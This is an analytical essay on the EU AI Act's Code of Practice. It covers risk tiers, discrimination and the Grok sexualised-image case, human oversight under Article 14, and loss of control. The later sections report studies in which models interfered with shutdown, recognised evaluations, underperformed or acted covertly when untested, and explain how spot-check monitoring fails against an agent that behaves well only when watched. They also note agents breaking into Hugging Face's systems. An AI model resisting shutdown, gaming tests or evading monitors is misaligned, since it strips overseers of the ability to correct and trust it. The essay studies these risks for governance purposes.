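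For example, M may be unable to explain why it ranks a job applicant low. The company can leave this weakness out of its assessment if it contributes to no systemic risk, even though it matters to the applicant. The same weakness matters to the assessment if M's reasoning becomes so hard to read that monitors cannot tell when a user is planning an attack. Judging weaknesses by their contribution to systemic risk helps engineers set priorities, but the Code cannot replace the 2019 list, because the applicant's interest in an explanation does not depend on any danger to society.

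Appendix 1.3 also lists capabilities that have no counterpart in the seven requirements, such as using tools, learning new tasks, planning over long periods and automating AI research. Customers value these capabilities, so a list of the properties of a good system gives no reason to worry about them. A risk assessment has to include them because attackers value them just as much.

The same property can reduce one risk and increase another. Unreliability is on the Code's list of sources, and an unreliable model in a power station would be dangerous. In the biology trial, however, unreliable answers held the novices back. A developer can tell which effect matters only by considering a particular scenario, so lawmakers could not have captured these risks by adding a general rule about how capable a model should be to the seven requirements. The need to consider scenarios is a stronger argument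 for a separate procedure than the four named risks, most of which the HLEG's wording could have covered.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Each signatory defines its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability for a mass-casualty attack and no test score above which a company must withhold a model. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring measurable tiers while giving companies too little guidance on how to turn them into working risk management. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while each follows its own framework.

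A stricter approach had expert support before the drafters finished the Code. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 78% agreed that red lines set by a third party, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them, would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits before release would be. The Code includes external evaluation but lets companies set the red lines. The survey is only moderate evidence that leaving the red lines to companies was a mistake, because few of the experts worked in industry and they had to assume that competent regulators would oversee the measures.

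The Code at least requires companies to set their criteria in advance. CSET (2025) reported that before the Code, companies had almost never defined acceptable risk and could decide how much to accept when they were about to release a model. It argued that predefined tiers make it harder for them to adjust their tolerance. This is mostly right, but a signatory may update its framework, and the chapter does not forbid it to relax a tier after seeing a model's results. It would have to explain the change in a log that the AI Office can read.

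The other reply is that the AI Office reviews the criteria. It receives the frameworks and model reports, and the Commission can fine companies whose measures fall short of Article 55. A company that set an unreasonably high tier would have to justify it to the regulator.

The review has weaknesses. A company can deliver the model report on the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim version, so the office may not see the full reasoning until the public is already using the model. The review's standard is also partly circular. Measures must be "appropriate", which can mean following best practice, and the Code defines best practice as what the providers of such models accept among themselves. In many places the Code requires signatories to go beyond this to the state of the art, but the state of the art is more useful for judging a test than for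 deciding what risk of deaths is acceptable.

The AI Office's capacity is a further problem. In their July 2025 statement, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafting chairs called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit and cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Even a well-staffed office could not closely examine hundreds of full reports and repeat the important tests, which is one reason the chairs wanted the Commission to limit the duties to the most advanced models.

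The public can check even less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive information. The documents that developers do publish can be informative, as the three precautionary decisions about biology in 2025 show. But the developers made those decisions because they could not rule out the danger, rather than because they had measured a probability of harm.

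Outsiders have begun to produce their own ratings. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) points out that the law does not specify which technical tests count as meaningful evidence. It sorts existing safety benchmarks under the four specified risks, adds reworded questions and more realistic tasks, and turns the results into grades, which range from B+ to F+. The grades let readers compare models on the same tests, which company reports rarely allow, but they don't show how much risk each company has decided to accept.

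## Discrimination and sexualised images: rights risks outside the specified list

Discrimination has its own heading among the seven requirements, but it is not one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must assess. The drafters listed it as a systemic risk in November 2024 and moved it to an optional list four months later. The final Code mentions it only as an example, along with non-consensual sexualised images. Less than six months after the Code appeared, Grok, a chatbot from a company that had signed the Safety and Security chapter, was producing sexualised images at very large scale.

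### How discrimination left the main list

According to *EU AI Act in Action*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the November 2024 draft listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and "large-scale illegal discrimination".

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-society organisation, objected to both adjectives in the last item. CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) argues that "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom equality law exists to protect. It also argues that "illegal" would exclude unfair treatment on grounds that EU equality law does not yet recognise, such as socio-economic status. The criticism of "large-scale" is strong because a model can treat every member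 of a small group badly and still affect few people. "Illegal" is easier to defend because it gives engineers an external standard, though it is unclear how equality law applies to a general-purpose model.

CDT Europe also wanted the drafters to add invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to the list. The drafters had left the last two undecided. In its survey on the draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked participants how the list should deal with them.

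| Version | Structure of the list | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | One list of six types | Listed last, limited to large-scale illegal discrimination |
| 19 December 2024 | "Selected" risks and "additional risks for consideration" | Apparently still selected |
| 11 March 2025 | Selected risks, and other risks for potential consideration | Optional |
| 10 July 2025 | Five broad types with examples, and four specified risks | An example, outside the four |

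A recital of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* separates selected risks from additional ones. Discrimination was probably still a selected risk in that draft, because critics of the March draft treated its removal as new. In its comments on the December draft, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had already asked the drafters to go further and name "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk.

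In March, the drafters also changed how companies had to use the list. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, signatories would select the systemic risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment". Few companies would volunteer to assess discrimination under this rule. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a company would consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and select it only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

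### The objections of March 2025

Sixteen organisations and individual experts, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights, wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen in protest. Their letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), cites another letter, published on 25 March by people who had negotiated the AI Act, including representatives of the Spanish presidency and the Parliament's rapporteurs, the members who had led its work on the law. The negotiators wrote that a systemic risk can be significant because of its reach or its effects on fundamental rights, and that the drafters had no reason to narrow the definition further.

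The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what some of them intended. It has less legal weight, because a court interprets the text that Parliament and the Council adopted, which includes the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The drafters made the change partly because these words seem to exclude a risk that older models pose to the same degree.

CDT replied that discrimination can grow with a model's capabilities. It cited research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. The wider evidence is mixed. Hacker and colleagues report that training on human or AI feedback can reduce explicit bias in large models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. A large comparison of models found that bias depended heavily on the model and the context. These findings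 undermine a general assumption that discrimination is no worse at the frontier, but they do not show that it is always worse there.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. They argue that it affects the Union market because biased hiring keeps workers out of jobs that suit them and biased credit scoring restricts access to capital. This argument is convincing, but their argument about specificity is weaker because the evidence on bias is mixed and the rest of the argument relies largely on the popularity of advanced models.

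The drafters' other legal reason was that existing law could deal better with the risks on the optional list. They pointed to the AI Act's rules for systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act. CDT examined these one at a time and found gaps in each:

- *The AI Act's rules for systems.* A product built on a systemic-risk model may be neither high-risk nor subject to disclosure duties. Even for a high-risk system, the provider has to manage only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. Bias inside somebody else's model may not be among them.
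- *Data protection law.* Regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, so companies do not know in advance which safeguards they need.
- *The DSA.* Its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights applies only to very large platforms and search engines. The developer of a model has this duty only if it also runs such a service.
- *The Digital Markets Act.* It covers only designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

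The drafters' argument is stronger for discrimination in hiring than for most other rights risks, because the high-risk rules cover biased data. But the March draft would not have required the model's developer to tell the provider of a hiring tool how it had looked for bias in its own data.

There is a technical reason to address child sexual abuse material at the level of the model. CDT Europe points out that the most effective existing detection methods recognise images already known to investigators. These methods are much less effective against newly generated images, and platforms that receive such images downstream face the same problem. The developer can remove abusive material from the training data and stop the model from generating more.

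The drafting chairs had explained that they wanted to make compliance easy by using a kind of safety framework that many companies already had. The civil-society letter's signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks the chairs cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If the frameworks had these gaps, a Code modelled on them would probably have them too. The signatories suspected that the chairs were under pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign.

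Companies had a legitimate concern about cost. Hacker and colleagues note that including rights risks on equal terms would have made a provider's obligations less certain and its costs harder to calculate. Offensive cyber skills can be tested and scored, but people disagree about what fair treatment requires. Developers did not all want the same list, however. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, had criticised the risks selected in the first draft. Its comments on the March draft, *EU AI Act*, criticise the selection again and ask for more attention to immediate concerns.

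CDT Europe made a similar argument about priorities in 2024, when it called weapons and loss of control speculative compared with discrimination. AISI's 2026 tests have weakened part of that argument, because cyber offence is no longer a speculative risk. But the evidence of discrimination is no weaker, and a developer can test for both cyber offence and discrimination.

### The final Code and the fundamental-rights gap

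The drafters changed the structure again for the final text. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists risks to fundamental rights as one of five broad types in Appendix 1.1. Its examples include risks to non-discrimination and privacy, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Appendix 1.1 also covers the environment, which CDT had found missing from the March draft. The four specified risks are listed separately in Appendix 1.4.

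ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomes the end of the distinction between "selected" and "other" risks, and concludes that the Code no longer treats rights as secondary. ALLAI took part in the drafting and argued for this change. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, still find a fundamental-rights gap. They accept that the open-ended search for risks can bring discrimination back in, but doubt that companies and the AI Office will give it much attention when the Code focuses on the four specified risks.

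A company looking for the systemic risks of a new model has to draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1 when it compiles its first list, so it can no longer ignore discrimination, as it could have under the March draft. It then analyses each risk on the list, including whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, which is one of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. If the company finds that an older model is just as biased, it can drop discrimination at this stage, although it cannot drop biological weapons or the other specified risks in this way.

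The later steps also differ, because a company must set measurable tiers for the four specified risks but not for bias. So although companies must now examine discrimination, they remain largely free to decide whether to change or withhold a model because of what they find.

### Grok and the sexualised images on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which owned X at the time. It posted the altered images in public replies, and some of them showed children.

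The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate images made without consent from the rest, so it does not show how many people were victims. In January 2026, X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

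Authorities mostly used laws other than the AI Act. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA to find out whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform. The Irish data protection authority opened an inquiry under data protection law, and the British regulator Ofcom investigated X under the Online Safety Act.

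The DSA suits this case well because X is a very large platform and has to assess risks that include gender-based violence. Hacker and colleagues describe Grok as a nearly perfect example of the risk that arises when a company builds a model into a platform. The model made the images, and the platform supplied the photographs, the audience and the means of spreading the results. They recommend that providers assess these effects together, since testing only the model or reviewing only the platform's moderation would not show the full harm.

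But the DSA applied only because the images appeared on X. If xAI had offered the same image tool only through an app with a few million users, the duties for very large platforms would not have covered it, even though the people in the photographs would have had much the same complaint.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not used the AI Act's systemic-risk rules over these images. In January 2026 it could not yet impose fines under them, and it has not named the companies that received its later requests about safety. The law also favours using the DSA in such cases, because under recital 118 of the AI Act a very large platform's work under the DSA normally counts towards its AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues say the Commission's Omnibus proposal would have left prior investigation of such combined services to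 its DSA team.

As a signatory, xAI had still undertaken to consider non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material when it compiled its list of risks, if the model behind the images was a systemic-risk model. ALLAI notes that signatories must also report serious incidents, and that they have 15 days to report a violation of fundamental rights after learning that the model was involved. It is not public whether xAI took either step over these images.

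The company could have argued that it had no further duty. Hacker and colleagues point out that image models well behind the frontier can produce sexualised deepfakes. Grok was unusual less for its skill at editing photographs than because anyone on X could use it with a short public reply. On the narrower reading of "specific", the risk might not count as systemic, because it comes from wide access and weak safeguards, and a mediocre model can pose it too. If the images came from a separate image model, that model would have had to qualify as a systemic-risk model in its own right. The drafters named the harm in the Code, but a company could plausibly use the Act's definition to set it aside.

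### The ban from December 2026

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not ban AI for making intimate images without consent. In response to such images, Parliament and the Council added a ban during the 2026 negotiations, along with a ban on AI for child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to providers and deployers of AI systems from 2 December 2026.

The bans do not depend on training compute or on how a system compares with the best models, so they can cover a small "nudifying" app that the systemic-risk rules would not. Authorities also do not have to argue about whether the harm affects the Union market. The bans are closer in form to the red lines that members of the HLEG had wanted in 2019 than to the seven requirements or the systemic-risk procedure.

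The ban is easy to apply to an app sold for undressing people in photographs. It is harder to apply to a general image tool, because most of the tool's uses are lawful and the authorities will have to judge whether its provider did enough to prevent the others. CDT Europe, which had asked for duties on such images, warned that crude filters could also block sex education or make a model worse at producing harmless pictures. Private users are mostly outside the ban, since the Act does not treat someone who uses a system for personal purposes as a deployer, so action against them has to rely on criminal law.

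### What the new category lost

A developer who worked through the seven requirements in good faith would certainly consider discrimination, because the fifth explicitly mentions it. Sexualised images have no heading of their own, but several requirements are relevant to them. The first includes respect for fundamental rights, the second covers abuse by malicious actors, and the third protects personal data. Someone building a tool that edits photographs of people should think of this misuse very early.

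The list is less reliable when one company builds a product on another's model. For example, a firm that sells a hiring tool may be unable to correct a bias that comes from the model's training. This problem did not arise in the Grok case, because one company controlled the model, the chatbot and the platform. A binding version of the list would have applied to xAI at every stage.

A system could not easily satisfy all seven requirements without reducing these harms. A hiring tool that puts one ethnic group at an unfair disadvantage fails the fairness requirement. A chatbot that alters photos of strangers on request to make them appear undressed fails on privacy and on protection against abuse. The main exception is correlated failure, when many tools share the same small bias.

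On discrimination, the systemic-risk rules are narrower than the HLEG's 2019 list, because a company may be able to exclude a form of discrimination if weaker models share it. The HLEG's requirement has no such exclusion, and it protects a single applicant as well as a large group. Parliament's 2023 text would have kept part of this protection for every foundation model through a duty to examine data sources for bias, which the Code only partly replaces.

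The HLEG's guidelines had no legal force, so no authority could have fined xAI for ignoring them, and nothing suggests that a voluntary checklist would have delayed a popular feature. The systemic-risk rules at least let the AI Office demand a company's reasoning and challenge it if the company dismissed a rights risk too easily. Making protection against discrimination enforceable required a binding duty on model developers as well as on those who build systems, but it did not require a new concept.

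## Human oversight requirements and the risk of losing control

Of the four specified risks in the Code, loss of control seems closest to something the HLEG had already covered. The group's first requirement is human agency and oversight, and people who cannot stop a model are not overseeing it. Even a strict oversight rule may not prevent loss of control, however, because most such rules cover how to supervise a system that still responds to people. They may not help anyone find out whether it will keep responding.

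### Three forms of oversight

The HLEG named three forms of oversight in 2019 and defined them in the glossary of *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can act through software, to maintain its servers.

- *Human-in-the-loop.* An engineer approves each of the agent's commands before it runs.
- *Human-on-the-loop.* Engineers limit which files the agent may change when they design the system, and watch a log of its actions once it is running.
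- *Human-in-command.* The company's managers consider the agent's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects and decide when and how to use it. They may keep it away from the payroll server, or decide not to use it at all.

The group admitted that the first form is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". If an engineer had to approve every command, the company would lose most of the agent's benefit. An engineer who approves hundreds of commands a day may also stop reading them.

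The High-Level Expert Group on AI said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. This is sensible for most machines, because their behaviour in a test is good evidence of their behaviour later. But the group did not say how little oversight is too little for any amount of testing to make up for.

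In the assessment list, a company records whether its system is autonomous or self-learning and which forms of oversight it uses. It also records whether the overseers have had specific training and whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects on users and other people. The company then states whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and whether it has taken specific measures to reflect the system's autonomous or self-learning nature. Another part of the list covers users who rely on a system too much.

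These questions could help the company with the server agent. The company might discover that nobody on the night shift knows how to halt the agent. But after one successful drill, it could truthfully answer yes to the question about stopping. It would have no particular reason to ask whether the agent could alter the stop procedure, which may be software on the same servers the agent maintains.

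The question about self-learning systems should be more useful, but the glossary weakens it by defining such a system as one that recognises patterns in training data without supervision. That describes the first stage of training for almost every large language model, so it does not single out systems that keep changing after release. The group had a separate term for those, "online continual learning".

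The group had members who knew about the danger, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was one of seven people who worked on revising the safety questions. The list more likely omits the danger because it had to suit every kind of AI system, and in 2020 very few organisations had one that could have interfered with its own stop procedure.

### Article 14, clause by clause

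Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed this requirement, but the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows no changes to the article's wording.

The first paragraph requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the second, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems.

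Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under the HLEG's rule, more testing makes up for less oversight. Article 14 instead appears to require more oversight as autonomy grows, although autonomy often makes oversight difficult.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do. For a tool that ranks job applicants, a recruiter must be able to:

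- understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves strangely;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the rankings correctly;
- ignore or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the tool;
- interrupt the tool with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last paragraph adds that nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred. But the second check adds very little if both people defer to the machine.

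These provisions work only under certain conditions, which usually hold for a hiring tool but may not hold for a very capable model.

| Condition | Related part of Article 14 | A case in which it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has the job of overseeing a system in use | Oversight by assigned people during use | A developer is still training the model or testing it internally |
| Decisions are slow enough to check | The power to override and intervene | An agent takes thousands of actions an hour |
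| Outputs show what the system is doing | Monitoring and interpretation | A model gives a plausible reason that did not determine its action |
| The system does not work against being stopped | The stop function | A model disables the stop procedure or continues elsewhere |

### How well people catch errors

Even when these conditions hold, people often miss a machine's mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is old and well documented in settings such as aviation, and cite research on it in medicine, recruitment and public administration. One of the medical reviews, by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), covered 74 studies. In a pooled analysis of some of them, wrong advice from medical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%.

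A more recent experiment found much larger differences. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When a suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%, so experience protected them only partly.

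Other results are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. In an older study of simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Automation bias therefore depends heavily on the task and how an organisation arranges the work.

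Article 14 requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias. This is a problem because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, the bias appears in the deployer's organisation, where workload, training and management all affect it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent overseers, but not to make them aware of the bias. Awareness also doesn't guarantee prevention, since a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still accept every ranking when tired. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a breach would be hard to prove, because for many decisions nobody can say what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

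An agent can also act faster than a person can check its actions. Suppose the server agent takes 1,200 actions an hour and an engineer needs 30 seconds to check each one. The engineer can check 120 an hour, or one in ten. If 1% of the actions are harmful, the agent will take 12 harmful actions an hour and the engineer will check 1.2 of them on average. If the engineer recognises half of those as harmful, they will catch 0.6 an hour, or 5% of the harmful actions.

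Sampling the agent's actions is poor protection against any single mistake, but it may be adequate oversight. In an eight-hour shift the engineer would find about five harmful actions, enough to conclude that something is wrong and switch the agent off. Checking a sample works because the errors in it are typical of the rest. It fails if the agent behaves well whenever a check is likely, because the sample will then appear free of harmful actions, however many the agent takes outside it.

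Studies of automation bias examine how people fail to notice a machine's mistakes. Better training, fewer cases per person and clearer displays can reduce that problem. The studies do not cover loss of control over a machine. A hospital whose radiologists miss half of a machine's errors has a serious problem, but it can still turn the machine off.

### Loss of control in recital 110 and the Code

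Recital 110 of the AI Act includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", along with intentional misuse, among the risks that international approaches have identified. Lawmakers also recognised in the recital that systemic risk can arise at any point in a model's lifecycle.

The Code's definition, under which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, is more exact. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Safety and Security chapter also lists where the risk may come from:

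- *Misalignment.* The model pursues something other than what people intend or value.
- *Self-reasoning.* The model can reason about itself and its situation, including whether it is in a test.
- *Deception.* The model systematically produces false beliefs in others, for example by underperforming when it detects an evaluation.
- *Resistance and power-seeking.* The model resists changes to its goals, or tries to gain more influence or resources than its task requires.
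- *Self-replication and self-improvement.* The model copies or improves itself, or creates or improves other AI models without human direction.

The recital attributes the problem of control to poor alignment. The Code defines the problem as people losing the ability to redirect a model, and treats misalignment as only one possible cause. The Code's definition is more useful to an engineer because testing whether people can redirect a model is easier than establishing the model's goals.

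When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run a copy and the developer can no longer shut all the copies down. Read literally, the definition of loss of control might already cover this case, although each user can still stop their own copy. The list of sources suggests that the drafters meant something narrower, where the model's own behaviour is at least part of the reason people cannot stop it.

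Dependence is another unclear case. A hospital may come to rely so heavily on an AI system that staff can switch it off but don't dare to, because doing so would endanger patients. The human-in-command approach describes this problem better than the Code does, because under it managers should consider how far to rely on a system while they still have an alternative.

The Code lists both the level of human oversight and a model's ability to evade it as sources of risk, so a developer has to consider both. Article 14 covers the level of oversight in detail but barely addresses evasion.

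### Models that recognise tests or resist being stopped

Evidence about whether models would get around supervision was thin when lawmakers agreed on the Act in 2023. It has grown since, though most of it comes from artificial situations.

The most direct evidence is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. They gave models simple tasks and warned them that they might be shut down before finishing. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. In the most extreme condition, this happened in 97% of runs.

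The rate of interference with shutdown varied greatly with the wording and position of the instructions, which makes the result hard to interpret. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models they tested stopped interfering. They concluded that the models had probably been trying to complete an ambiguous assignment, and that the results did not show a drive to survive.

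This is a good objection to dramatic readings of the experiment, but the result is still a concern. A stop function has to work even when the instructions are badly written, because people in an emergency seldom have time to improve them. It would also make little difference to the company with the server agent whether the agent disabled the stop procedure to survive or to finish an update.

Evidence that models recognise tests depends less on a single set-up. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to judge which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real interaction 83% of the time. The human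 comparison group scored higher than the models, at 0.92.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information it should have reported, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also referred more often to being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not suspect a test.

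In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, concluded that models more commonly distinguished tests from real use than before. The experts also judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a lasting way. They made this judgement before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

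These findings undermine two of the conditions for oversight in the table, though they don't show that any model has a settled aim of avoiding control. Developers can no longer assume that a model's outputs in a test show how it will behave elsewhere, or that it will leave a stop mechanism alone when told to. The first finding also weakens the HLEG's rule that more testing should compensate for less oversight. If a model behaves better during tests, the systems with the least supervision depend most on evidence that may be misleading.

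### Whether oversight rules can cover loss of control

The case for a separate category starts from the difference between a duty and the ability to carry it out. People exercise oversight while they operate a system, and loss of control is a condition in which they can no longer do so. A rule that drivers must brake for pedestrians is useful, but it does not help the manufacturer find out whether the brakes will fail, and a driver whose brakes have failed cannot comply with it.

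This argument is weaker against Article 14 than it first appears, because the article also places a duty on providers. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and halt them safely. A system that disables its own stop button does not meet that requirement. In this sense, loss of control is a failure of oversight under the Act, and lawyers would not need another concept to call it unlawful.

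But the provider may be unable to discover the breach. It can document 50 drills in which the stop button worked, but if the system can tell a drill from an emergency, those drills are weak evidence that the button will work in an emergency. Article 14 also covers only the risks of a high-risk system in use. The server agent would probably not be high-risk unless it served as a safety component of critical infrastructure. A model that copied itself to other computers during training would have no deployer to press the button.

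Human-in-command is broader than anything in Article 14. It includes the decision not to use a system and covers the system's effects on society. If managers took this seriously, they would not deploy a system they had reason to think they could not stop. The HLEG's second requirement supports the same conclusion. In the assessment list, a reliable system "behaves as expected", even with new inputs. A company also has to consider whether the system is meeting its intended goals and when a change is large enough to justify a new safety review.

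Together, these passages describe the right outcome. A model that deceives its testers does not behave as expected, and if nobody can shut a model down, nobody is in command of it. A system that is out of control therefore cannot truly satisfy the HLEG's requirements. Such a system could still appear to satisfy them all, and a conscientious assessor who followed the list would have no reason to look further.

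The High-Level Expert Group on AI thought of opponents as outsiders. The introduction to the robustness section mentions other agents, "human or artificial", that may act against the system. The questions that follow cover attackers who tamper with the training data, fool the model with altered inputs or extract information from it. They do not cover the possibility that the system might undermine its own assessment. That possibility was closer to the self-improving AI discussed in the group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018), a topic the group had largely removed by the final text.

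Human-in-command also depends on knowledge that the person in command may not have. A manager who buys the server agent cannot examine how the underlying model behaved in training or run versions of it without safeguards, but the developer can. Lawmakers could have solved this by applying the HLEG's oversight requirement to model developers, much as Parliament tried to do in 2023 when it asked for corrigible models. They would still have had to add a check for whether the model itself interferes with oversight, which neither the requirement nor its checklist includes.

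The seven requirements therefore set a standard that a model out of control would violate, but they would not lead a developer to suspect this risk and test for it. This gap is larger than the one for biological weapons or cyber-attacks, where the term "dual use" gives a conscientious developer a place to start. It is smaller than the gap for correlated failure, where the list addresses the wrong object.

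### What the Code adds and how mature its tests are

The Code adds that suspicion and applies it in several measures. Signatories have to guard against models deliberately underperforming in tests and give outside evaluators access, where available, to a model's *chain of thought*, the intermediate text it produces before it answers. Their security measures have to protect against insiders, including models. Developers must isolate a model so that it cannot copy its own parameters out of secure storage. If a serious security breach of this kind occurs, they have five days to report it after learning that the model was involved.

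Near misses also count under the Code. If a model tries to copy itself and fails, the developer may have to reconsider its reasons for calling the risk acceptable and update its report to the AI Office. A stop button that eventually worked would be a success under Article 14, but the need to press it could still be evidence about the model under the Code.

This procedure goes well beyond naming the risk, but it requires measurements, and methods for measuring loss of control are still at an early stage. The drafters acknowledged in a recital that finding the most effective ways to make models safe "remains an evolving challenge". The last item in their list of examples, "other emerging safety mitigations", includes defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards.

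Parts of the procedure fit misuse better than loss of control. For cyber-attacks, testers can study what the attackers in the scenario do and use that as a standard to match. A model that escapes control by itself may have no attacker behind it, so testers have no such standard, and a test may find nothing only because they looked in the wrong place.

The chain of thought is useful but incomplete evidence, because a model can leave out considerations that influenced its answer. The Code mentions that developers may clean the training data to try to prevent such unfaithful reasoning. Signatories must also describe the limitations of their safeguards, such as when training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. If a developer removes every visible sign of deception, current tests cannot always determine whether the model is still deceptive.

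The required risk tiers are based on capabilities, although signatories may add *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do. Putting capabilities first makes sense for biological weapons, because a malicious user supplies the intention and the model needs only the knowledge. Loss of control usually requires both capability and propensity. A model that could copy itself but never does is less dangerous than one that tries whenever it has the chance. However, tiers based on propensity would depend on tests that models may recognise, which could make the results unreliable.

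In practice, a developer can justify a release more reliably by showing that the model is too weak to escape control, whatever it tends to do. Testers can explicitly instruct the model to complete a task, such as copying itself within a closed network. If it fails after a serious attempt, its tendencies hardly matter. It may still have failed on purpose, but testers can reduce this doubt by training the model on similar tasks and seeing whether its results improve.

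This argument works only for models that fail such tasks. Once a model can complete them, its developer has to rely on safeguards and on evidence about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. The Code does not say how strong that evidence must be. It requires a safety margin that accounts for the possibility that a model might subvert safeguards, but each company decides the margin's size. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. This gives the AI Office grounds to challenge a company that treats a clean test result as proof, but it does not yet give the Office a tested method for deciding how much evidence is enough.

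## The agent incidents of 2026 under both frameworks

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report on 26 August, so there is enough evidence to ask what each framework would have required.

### The attack on Hugging Face

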